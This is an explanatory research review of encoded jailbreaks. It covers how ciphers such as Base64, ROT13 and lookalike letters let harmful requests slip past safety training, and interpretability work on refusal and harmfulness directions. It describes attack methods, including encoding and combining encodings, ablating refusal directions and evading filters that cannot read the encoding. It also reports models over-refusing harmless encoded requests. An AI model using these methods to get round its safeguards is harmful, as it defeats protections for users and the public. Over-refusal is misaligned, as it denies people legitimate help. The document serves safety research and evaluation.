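# Do encoded jailbreaks work because language models fail to recognise harm?

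## What are encoded jailbreaks, and what does it mean for a model to recognise harm?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions a developer has placed on a language model's output. An encoded jailbreak does this by disguising a harmful request, for example with a cipher or deliberate misspellings, so that the model answers a request it would refuse in ordinary words. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is an ordinary user typing into the system.

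The restrictions come largely from training. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large amount of internet text, teaching it to predict the next piece of text. This gives the model many capabilities, some of them unwelcome. Later training includes safety training, which curbs harmful output, partly by teaching the model to refuse some requests. Safety training includes fine-tuning on answers that people have labelled as ideal, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards the kind of answers people prefer.

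The usual explanation of encoded jailbreaks is mismatched generalization, in which a model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. This does not explain what goes wrong inside the model. One proposal is that the model understands the encoded text, but whatever in it normally responds to harm does not respond.

### The encodings

The harmless phrase "bake bread" is enough to show the main families.

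| Encoding | "bake bread" becomes | How a reader recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | YmFrZSBicmVhZA== | Turn each group of four characters back into three bytes |
| ROT13 | onxr oernq | Move every letter 13 places along the alphabet |
| Leetspeak | b4k3 br34d | Read the digits as the letters they resemble |
| Lookalike letters | bаkе brеаd | Swap the Cyrillic а and е for the Latin letters |
| Token splitting | b.a.k.e b.r.e.a.d | Drop the dots |
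| Code word | bake clouds | Know from the context that "clouds" stands for bread |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, groups Base64, alternative alphabets and token splitting with translation into languages that have little training data, and treats rewording as a separate family. Code words are closer to rewording, because the prompt is still in normally spelled English and only what the code words refer to has changed.

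The encodings differ in how much of the original text they preserve. Leetspeak leaves the consonants unchanged. ROT13 keeps the length of each word and the pattern of repeated letters. Base64 keeps neither, and because it encodes three bytes at a time, the encoding of a word depends on where the word starts in the text. For example, "bread" on its own becomes YnJlYWQ=, which looks nothing like the end of the longer string in the table.

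In this report, an encoded request is one whose text has been transformed but whose meaning can still be recovered. Plain text is the same request before the transformation. Decoding means recovering the meaning, which a model can do in writing, by spelling out the plain text, or only in its internal computation.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks that are often common words. "Bread" may be a single token, while a Base64 string breaks into several fragments with no meaning of their own. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each position separately. The vectors at each layer and token position are the model's activations.

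Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which adds marker tokens after the request to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens have no content of their own, but the model processes them after everything the user wrote, so their activations can carry information about the whole request.

Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The standard way to find one is the difference of means. Take the activations at one layer and one position for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

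r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference between them is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). A request's score along this direction is the dot product of its activation with u. The harmful requests score 6.4 and 9.2, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6. If an encoded harmful request produced the activation (2, 2), it would score 2.8, between the two harmless requests, which is how a failure to recognise harm would appear in this example.

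Two common ways to intervene on a direction are addition and ablation. Adding r to an activation moves it towards the harmful side, so the harmless mean (2, 2) becomes (5, 6). Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, using the formula x − (x · u)u. For the activation (4, 4), the component is 5.6, and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which scores zero.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. A common measure of its quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. In the toy data, both harmful requests score higher than both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. If the harmful requests had scored 3.1 and 2.2 instead, only two of the four pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.5,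 the same as guessing.

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting harmfulness. If the harmful requests in a test set tend to be longer than the harmless ones, the probe can do well by picking up length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues encountered this problem when they probed encoded text for *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026). Even a probe that does detect harmfulness shows only that the information is present. Interventions can test whether the model uses that information by changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

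### From a refusal direction to a harmfulness direction

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. This gave many candidate vectors per model, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation data.

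Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and position, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model was asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health and replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous.

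In the yoga reply, the added vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful and therefore refuse. Or it may have made the model refuse directly, with the reply mentioning danger only because refusals usually do. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the harmful instructions used to derive the vector were mostly also the ones the models refused.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several independent ones, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible ones. Many of these directions were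 clearly different, yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. So a refusal direction here means any direction that raises or lowers the chance of refusing, and a model may have several.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied the ambiguity in the yoga reply. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the entire prompt, template included. For the request "tell me how to bake bread", the first is the end of "bread" and the second is the last marker before the reply.

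Harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses help show whether its activations reflect harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the activations for these cases clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

Clustering alone does not settle the matter because, as an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes, the final token may also encode harmfulness, and the model may simply have misjudged the instructions it handled wrongly. The researchers therefore ran a steering test, which they call the reply inversion task. They compared the harmfulness direction, which is the direction between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, with the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding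 either one makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers needed a test other than refusal to distinguish them. They attached a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

When asked whether a user's request to make a cake is harmful, the unsteered model answers "No". In the version on Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a harmful request, the unsteered model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction pushes the answer to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. A vector that carried a judgement of harm should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote the wording of refusal, while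 the harmfulness direction seems to change how the model classifies the request.

This is good evidence that the two are different, though how cleanly they separate varies between models and layers. The usual measure is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 2 the cosine was around 0.1. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions lie close together in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones, so a single cosine per model is hard to interpret without knowing the layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and repeated the steering test on other models. In Qwen2.5-14B the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first,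 but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the added vector to a random control. The causal evidence from steering is therefore weaker than the geometric evidence from cosines.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful jailbreaks that used nonsense suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The signal for refusal was low in all of them, but the signal for harmfulness stayed high for some kinds. None of these techniques encodes the request, so the result shows that a model can register harm and still comply, but it doesn't show whether this happens with Base64 or a code word.

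### Where the chain can break

A model recognises harm if its activations for a request fall on the harmful side of a boundary that separates harmful from harmless requests in general. In the stronger sense, moving the activations across that boundary must also change what the model does. Neither sense implies that the model is aware of the harm.

To refuse an encoded request because of its content, a model must decode the request, then represent the decoded request as harmful, and then refuse. The hypothesis is that encoded jailbreaks work because the model decodes the request but fails to represent it as harmful. Rival hypotheses are that a different step fails, or that the model represents the request as harmful too late to refuse it.

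| Break in the chain | Expected behaviour | Expected activations |
|---|---|---|
| No decoding | The model cannot restate the request, and its answers miss the point for harmful and harmless requests alike | Neither topic nor harm is readable |
| Recognition failure | The model restates the request correctly and answers harmful and harmless requests alike | Topic is readable, but a harmfulness probe trained on plain text scores near 0.5 |
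| Unused recognition | The model answers, but may call the request harmful if someone asks | The harmfulness probe scores well by the end of the request, while the refusal signal stays low |
| Late recognition | The model starts to answer, and sometimes breaks off or adds a warning | The harmfulness signal is low at the end of the request and rises during the answer |

The most useful behavioural measure is the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. If a model refuses 60 of 100 encoded harmful requests and 55 of 100 harmless requests in the same encoding, the gap is 5 points, and most of those refusals are probably a reaction to the encoding rather than to the harm. A small gap is consistent with every row of the table, so behaviour can show that harm makes little difference to refusal, but not which step failed.

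Failure to decode the request is the easiest possibility to rule out. If a model gives a detailed and relevant answer to an encoded request, it must have recovered the meaning by the time it wrote that answer. The possibility still matters for smaller models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. It is unsurprising if a probe finds no harm in a model that cannot decode the request.

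A harmfulness probe cannot establish that a model failed to recognise harm without a separate test of decoding, because the model may not have decoded the prompt at all. Zhang and colleagues studied guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for another model. They separated failures where the guard never represented the harmful content from those where it did but still let the prompt through. On their account, more training on verdicts can help only with the second kind. But the first kind includes both guards that could not decode the cipher and guards that decoded it but missed the harm. Where their probe failed its controls, they call the encoding "unmeasured" rather than undecoded, because the harm might be represented in a form that a simple probe cannot detect, or at a layer they did not check.

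Reblitz-Richardson's experiments give some reason to think that refusal draws on only part of what a model represents. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping the moral content of the activations between matched pairs of requests reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements, but only 24% of that on refusal. With 42 pairs, this difference could be due to chance. In Llama-3.1-8B the two figures were close, at 79% and 85%, so the link between representing harm and refusing may well depend on the model.

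Steering can help distinguish a model that fails to recognise harm from one that recognises it but doesn't use that information to refuse. If the harm signal is missing, adding it should restore refusal. If the signal is already present but unused, adding more should have less effect. The test needs a control because a large enough disturbance can make a model refuse whether or not it carries a harm signal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined a different jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Adding the harm direction restored refusal 17 to 34 percentage points more often than adding a random vector of equal size. Replacing the whole activation restored refusal every time, even when the replacement came from a harmless request.

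Detecting late recognition requires measuring beyond the prompt. Chua and colleagues also extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For one attack that rewords the request, the harmfulness signal was negative at the prompt and strong during the answer, when the model was already complying. The attack succeeded even though it raised the refusal signal at the prompt, so the signal along one direction does not determine what a model will do. Encoded requests give a further reason to expect late recognition, because once a model has written out the decoded text, it can draw on plain words for the rest of its answer. Measuring only up to the end of the prompt would misclassify such a case as a failure to recognise harm.

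## Why can models decode text that their safety training does not cover?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed mismatched generalization as one of two explanations for why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still answered some harmful requests after extensive safety training. The other explanation is competing objectives. Training also rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text naturally, and a prompt can make these aims conflict with refusal. Base64 is the paper's main example of mismatched generalization.

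### The argument from training data

Models can decode such text, the argument goes, because pre-training uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does. Some of the pre-training text is Base64, which programmers use to store files as text, so a large enough model learns to read it. Instruction training then carries over to Base64, and the model follows instructions written that way too. Safety training probably contains almost no harmful requests in Base64, so the model has never learned to refuse them and answers.

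Wei and colleagues were tentative about the last two steps. They could not see either company's training data, and they called it only "plausible" that the model fails to refuse because the input is so unlike its safety training.

Instruction training presumably contains very little Base64 either, yet instruction-following carries over to Base64 and refusal does not. A shortage of examples can't explain this difference by itself. Wei and colleagues noticed the difference and thought it could be worse in larger models, but they did not say what causes it.

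A recognition failure would explain why models follow encoded requests that they would refuse in plain text. A model needs only the meaning of an instruction to follow it, but to refuse, it must also represent that meaning as harmful, and that step might depend on features of plain text. Unused recognition would explain the asymmetry equally well. The model might represent the harm in any encoding but have learned to turn that representation into a refusal only when the request is in plain text. Late recognition would also explain it, if decoding takes up so much of the computation that the model registers the harm only after it has begun to answer. Mismatched generalization is a claim about training and behaviour, so it is compatible with all three internal failures.

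Recognising harm and producing harmful answers are separate abilities, and training can affect one without the other. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that removing about 0.001% or less of a model's parameters sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks, but the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. The separation was clearer in models with safety training than in those without it.

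Wei and colleagues' results hint that reading the request is only part of the problem. They used 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses, and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. GPT-4 answered one request in plain text, three when only the request was in Base64, and 11 when the reply had to be in Base64 too. Claude v1.3 answered none, none and 12. If the encoded request had slipped past whatever responds to harm, encoding the request alone should have been enough. Wei and colleagues concluded that the part of the answer already written also guides refusal, as one would expect if a model can recognise harm late, once plain words appear in its own reply.

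### How well models decode

Models decode text most accurately when the encoding is common on the internet. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on a benchmark of 240 harmless sentences in ten encodings. On average, the models decoded 36% of sentences in common encodings such as Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, and about 22% in encodings that were rare or that the researchers had invented. Leetspeak was the easiest to decode, at 46%.

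How well a model decodes text seems to depend more on how common the encoding is than on how hard its rule is. Moving each letter 12 places along the alphabet, which turns "bake bread" into "nmwq ndqmp", is no harder than moving it 13 places (ROT13), but hardly anyone uses it. GPT-4o decoded 98% of ROT13 requests in one of Handa and colleagues' tests. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which used a shift of 12, the same model got at most 36% of items exactly right, and four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters got none. The two tests differ in other ways, so the drop is only a rough measure of this effect.

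*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports a similar pattern in five models from 2024. With a shift of three ("ednh euhdg"), Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly and GPT-4o 90%. With Atbash, which reverses the alphabet ("yzpv yivzw"), Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 90%, but GPT-4o only 17%. All five models failed on Bacon's cipher. It has a simple rule that replaces each letter with a group of five ("b" becomes AAAAB), but it is rare online and multiplies the number of tokens by about eight.

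Exact-match scores understate how much a model understands. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that GPT models' attempts to decode Atbash were often close to the original text but did not match it. Handa and colleagues read some of their models' replies and found that a model could often infer the meaning of a request after decoding only parts of it.

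It is less clear whether models apply the rule of an encoding or guess likely words. When Handa and colleagues replaced the sentences with random characters, the decoding rate fell by 79% on average, which suggests that models guess a lot. Base64 may be a partial exception. *base64bench* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models had no tools and little or no written reasoning. The strings ranged from "Hello World" to long random sequences. The best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, handled random strings of medium length. Guessing familiar words doesn't help with random strings, so these models probably apply something like the rule, at least in part.

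Model size also makes a large difference. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5 with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For 15 common words, such as "water", they asked each model either to put the word into a cipher or to answer a dictionary definition in the cipher. This tests whether a model can write in the cipher, not whether it can read it, and a single wrong character counts as a failure. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

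| Encoding | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Shift of three | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |

These gaps make it harder to test whether models fail to recognise encoded harm. Looking at activations requires an open model, and small open models take little compute to study but often can't decode Base64 or ROT13 at all. Experiments on them have to use easier encodings, such as leetspeak or lookalike letters, and the results may not apply to a large model decoding Base64.

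### Understanding a request and working on it

A model might decode a question and still answer it badly. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, measured this with harmless biology and science questions. They put the questions through 28 jailbreak methods, 19 of which use ciphers, and calculated the share of accuracy that each model lost:

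loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ accuracy in plain text)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 64.6% to an average of 39.1% across the jailbreaks, a relative loss of 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, using maximum reasoning, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of about 6%. Across all five sets of questions, the average losses were 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Leetspeak and Base64 barely lowered the stronger models' scores.

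Much of the difference between models comes from how well they decode. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding a question successfully and answering it well. Haiku 4.5 lost between 30% and 40% on every set of questions, with no clear link to how much reasoning the questions needed. One would expect this pattern if the model often failed to decode the question in the first place.

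The stronger models lost more on questions that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured this need by how much a model's accuracy on plain text improved when it could reason before answering. The improvement was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and one point on a mostly factual test. Averaged over all the models, the losses under jailbreaks were 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the factual test. So a model can evidently understand an encoded question and still have less capacity to reason about it, although this evidence comes from only five sets of questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found no such pattern when Llama 3.1 70B solved mathematics problems from grade-school to competition level. The attacks in that study included rewording the problem, which may damage it in a different way from a cipher.

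Zhu and colleagues also did a preliminary test on an agent, a model that carries out a long task using tools. When given a task in cipher, the agent always decoded it once and then worked in plain text. When the researchers told it to keep using the encoding or other disguise throughout, its scores fell by 40% on average across nine methods. ROT13 lowered scores by less than 2%, while Morse code, in which "bread" is "-... .-. . .- -..", lowered them by 61%. The agent followed the instruction to stay in cipher only part of the time, so the effect of working in cipher throughout is uncertain.

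These tasks were harmless, and the agent was a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so the experiment doesn't test refusal. But if capable models handle harmful tasks the same way, they have the whole request in plain text before they start work. A model that then carried on would be failing to refuse a plain-text request, and the encoding would explain little. This is also why asking a model to write out the decoded request is a natural remedy to try.

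### Where the plain meaning appears inside a model

Some models seem to hold the plain meaning internally even while they write in code. The evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. Normally, a model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a high score makes a token a likely next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix W earlier:

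scores at layer l = W × (activation at layer l)

Implementations usually rescale the activation first. Suppose a model is about to write "oernq", which is ROT13 for "bread". If "bread" has the highest score at a middle layer, the model has the English word available there, even though it never writes it.

Fang and Marks (2025) used this method in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. Prompting did not produce legible ROT13 from any of the four open models they tried, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3-70B, so they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to reason in ROT13 and answer in English. They then asked it 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. In its ROT13 reasoning, the model correctly identified the person 74% of the time and the state 84% of the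 time.

While the model was writing a ROT13 word, the logit lens often showed the English word. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks then collected the top-scoring words from that layer and had a small model turn them into readable paragraphs. A larger model judged these paragraphs much closer to the real reasoning than paragraphs produced the same way from layer 40. The model that wrote the ROT13 seems to reason in something close to English and convert it to ROT13 near the end of its computation.

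Gross and colleagues saw the same order of events in smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" in leetspeak, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. The model then split the word into pieces at layer 28 and swapped the letters in the last two layers. When decoding a cipher into English, the models produced the whole English word at once instead of letter by letter. When Gemma 2 wrote Base64, however, the English word never appeared in its middle layers. A model can apparently become familiar enough with an encoding to produce it without passing through English, at least in any form that the logit lens detects.

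This is encouraging for finding harm in the activations, but it leaves the main question open. Fang and Marks studied a model writing down its own thoughts, whereas a jailbreak requires a model to read someone else's text. They had also trained the model on ROT13 versions of its own earlier English reasoning, which they acknowledge may have encouraged it to keep thinking in English. Because the logit lens identifies only words, the English name of a dangerous thing could appear at layer 58 without any response along the harmfulness direction. If a model judges harm mainly in its earlier layers, the word might also appear too late to affect that judgement. This last possibility is speculative and would need a probe to test.

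### Why compliance rates mislead

A model that can't decode a request looks safe. When Wei and colleagues sent the same 32 harmful requests in Base64 to GPT-4 and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3%. But 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear, and it also failed on a harmless Base64 request, because it couldn't read the encoding.

Refusal rates can mislead in the same way, because a model may also refuse a request that it cannot decode. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) includes two encodings that the models could not decode at all, and the models refused nearly every request written in them, harmful or harmless.

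A better measure is refusal conditional on decoding, which counts only the requests that the model understood:

conditional refusal = harmful requests decoded and refused ÷ harmful requests decoded

Here is an invented example, with 100 encoded harmful requests for each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded | 20 | 90 |
| Decoded and refused | 4 | 63 |
| Decoded and answered | 16 | 27 |
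| Not decoded | 80 | 10 |
| Compliance rate | 16% | 27% |
| Refusal conditional on decoding | 20% | 70% |

Model A has the lower compliance rate, but it answers four out of five harmful requests that it understands, while model B refuses most of those that it understands. The compliance rates don't show this difference, which suggests that only model B's safety training had much effect on encoded text.

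It is hard to know which requests a model decoded. Researchers can ask it to write out the plain text, but a cautious model may refuse when the text is harmful. Maskey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts encoded with a shift of three, but only 64% of harmful instructions, and attributed the drop to safety training. GPT-4o's rate fell from 90% to 76%. Counting such refusals as decoding failures would make the most cautious models appear the worst at decoding. The drop also suggests that some part of the model had detected the harm, at least by the time it was writing out the text.

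Measuring decoding on similar harmless requests avoids this problem, as long as the two sets are equally easy to read. There is good evidence that they are for small models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests in 16 combinations of model and encoding. The two rates were within two percentage points in 15 of them, and differed by ten points in the other, where Tülu-3 read lookalike letters. But a rate for harmless requests is only an average, so we can't tell from it which harmful requests the model understood.

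Conditional refusal is also limited because the requests a model can decode are not a random sample. They tend to be shorter, as Handa and colleagues found short sentences about 19% easier than long ones. If the easy requests are also milder or more familiar, the conditional rate will not apply to the rest. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) addresses the same issue in mixed-language requests. Google's Gemini correctly recovered the content of 70% of the prompts. Including only those prompts changed the estimated effect on refusal from 5.3 percentage points to 4.6 for Spanish and to 6.0 for Chinese. The paper uses these restricted figures only as a check on the main result, because translation itself affects which prompts the model understands. The same caution makes sense for ciphers, where decoding rates vary much more.

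### Are stronger models more exposed?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because a larger model can read more encodings and safety training may not cover the new ones. They noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to.

The claim is easier to assess if compliance is split into two parts. If a model gives no useful answer to requests it can't decode, then:

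compliance rate = decoding rate × (1 − conditional refusal)

Better decoding raises the first factor, and better safety training lowers the second. Suppose model A in the invented example learned to decode 90 of the 100 requests but still refused only 20% of those. It would now answer 72 instead of 16. To still answer only 16, it would have to refuse 74 of the 90, or 82%.

Handa and colleagues measured both decoding and unsafe answers on 50 harmful requests. They also gave every prompt an extra sentence that nudged the model towards answering. The last column of the table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to plain-text requests with that sentence.

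| Model | Base64: decoded | Base64: unsafe | ROT13: decoded | ROT13: unsafe | Plain text: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 16% | 0% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 44% | 0% | 28% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 46% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 98% | 24% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 36% | 62% | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The ROT13 results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o support Wei and colleagues. Gemini could not read ROT13 and almost never gave an unsafe answer, while GPT-4o read nearly all of it and gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the requests. In Base64, which both could read, GPT-4o was again the better reader but gave far fewer unsafe answers than Gemini. As predicted, GPT-5 could read ROT13, decoding 40 of the 50 requests, but it gave no unsafe answers in either encoding.

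The two Llama models are poor evidence either way. With the added sentence, they gave unsafe answers to about half or more of the plain-text requests, and encoding the requests made unsafe answers less frequent. Llama-3.1-70B also gave unsafe answers to 28% of the ROT13 requests, although it decoded nothing. Handa and colleagues suggest that models pick up enough words to guess the meaning. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have labelled some replies unsafe that did not answer the request. The judge certainly affected the figures for gpt-oss-20b, where it often counted harmful material in the model's reasoning.

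Handa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable. Developers can add Base64 and ROT13 to safety training, but there are too many possible encodings to train on each one, and a strong model can learn an unfamiliar encoding from an explanation in the prompt. When the researchers combined two encodings, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers reached 78% in the worst case, well above its worst result with a single encoding. GPT-5's rose from zero to 8%, or four requests out of 50. Combining encodings therefore made even GPT-5 somewhat more vulnerable, but the effect was small compared with that on GPT-4o, the weaker reasoner.

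The evidence that GPT-4o is safe in Base64 is also weaker than the table suggests. On a second set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, it gave unsafe answers 51% of the time, compared with 10% on the first set. It decoded 96% of the Base64, almost the same as before, so the difference must come from the requests or from how the judge assessed the answers. Claims that a developer has fixed a particular encoding should therefore rest on more than one set of requests.

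Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64 will not detect a harmful request in Base64. Maskey and colleagues' results with a guard model called Llama Guard fit this well. They asked GPT-4o to decode harmful instructions in four ciphers. With no filter, it produced an exact copy of the plain text 42% of the time. This fell to 41% when Llama Guard checked the encoded input, and to 5% when it checked the decoded output instead. The filter could identify the harm once it was in plain text, though in this task it also blocked decoding that Maskey and colleagues considered legitimate.

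GPT-5's results show that decoding can improve without a matching rise in compliance. Stronger models are therefore more exposed only when decoding improves faster than conditional refusal, as seems to have happened between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-5 does not seem to have reached zero compliance by refusing anything that looks encoded. Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example by asking how to neutralise a poison, and GPT-5 generally answered them correctly in five less common encodings.

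## Does refusal of encoded requests depend on whether they are harmful?

A model that refuses an encoded harmful request may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse anything that looks encoded. To tell which, researchers have to send harmless requests in the same encoding, and they rarely do. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* surveys eleven papers on attacks that transform the request. Nine of the papers tested no harmless requests. Wei and colleagues sent one harmless question to check that the models could still answer questions under each attack. GPT-4 answered it correctly in Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, but one question is too few to estimate a refusal rate. Only Handa and colleagues measured how models treat a set of harmless requests in cipher.

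Large benchmarks have the same gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with eleven jailbreak attacks of various kinds. On average the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in plain text. These models may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the prompts or reacted to the jailbreak's form rather than its content. The judging may also be at fault. Maple and colleagues warn that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", and testing only harmful requests can't show which explanation is right.

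### Measuring the harm gap

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. It measures how much refusal depends on whether a request is harmful. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a gap of 100 points. At a gap of zero, the model refuses both kinds equally often, so a refusal gives no information about whether the request was harmful.

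The harmless requests have to be on the same topics as the harmful ones. Otherwise a model that refuses to discuss fraud at all would appear to recognise harm. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so even a well-designed model might not reach 100 points.

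*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* applies this measure to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using all 200 requests. The main encoding, lookalike letters, replaces up to 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic ones. "Bake bread" becomes "bаkе brеаd", which looks normal to a person but gives the model about four times as many tokens per character. Each encoded request followed a short announcement that the text was encoded, including the name of the encoding. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows refusals per 100 requests.

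| Model | Plain text: harmful | Plain text: harmless | Plain text: harm gap | Lookalike letters: harmful | Lookalike letters: harmless | Lookalike letters: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

When requests were written in lookalike letters, Llama refused 99 harmful ones, the most of the four models, but it also refused 99 harmless ones. The gap between its refusals of harmful and harmless requests therefore fell to 0, from 82 points in plain text (92 − 10). Harmful requests made up 90% of its refusals in plain text (92 of 102) but only 50% in lookalike letters (99 of 198), the same share that refusing at random would give. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama but kept a gap of 61 points.

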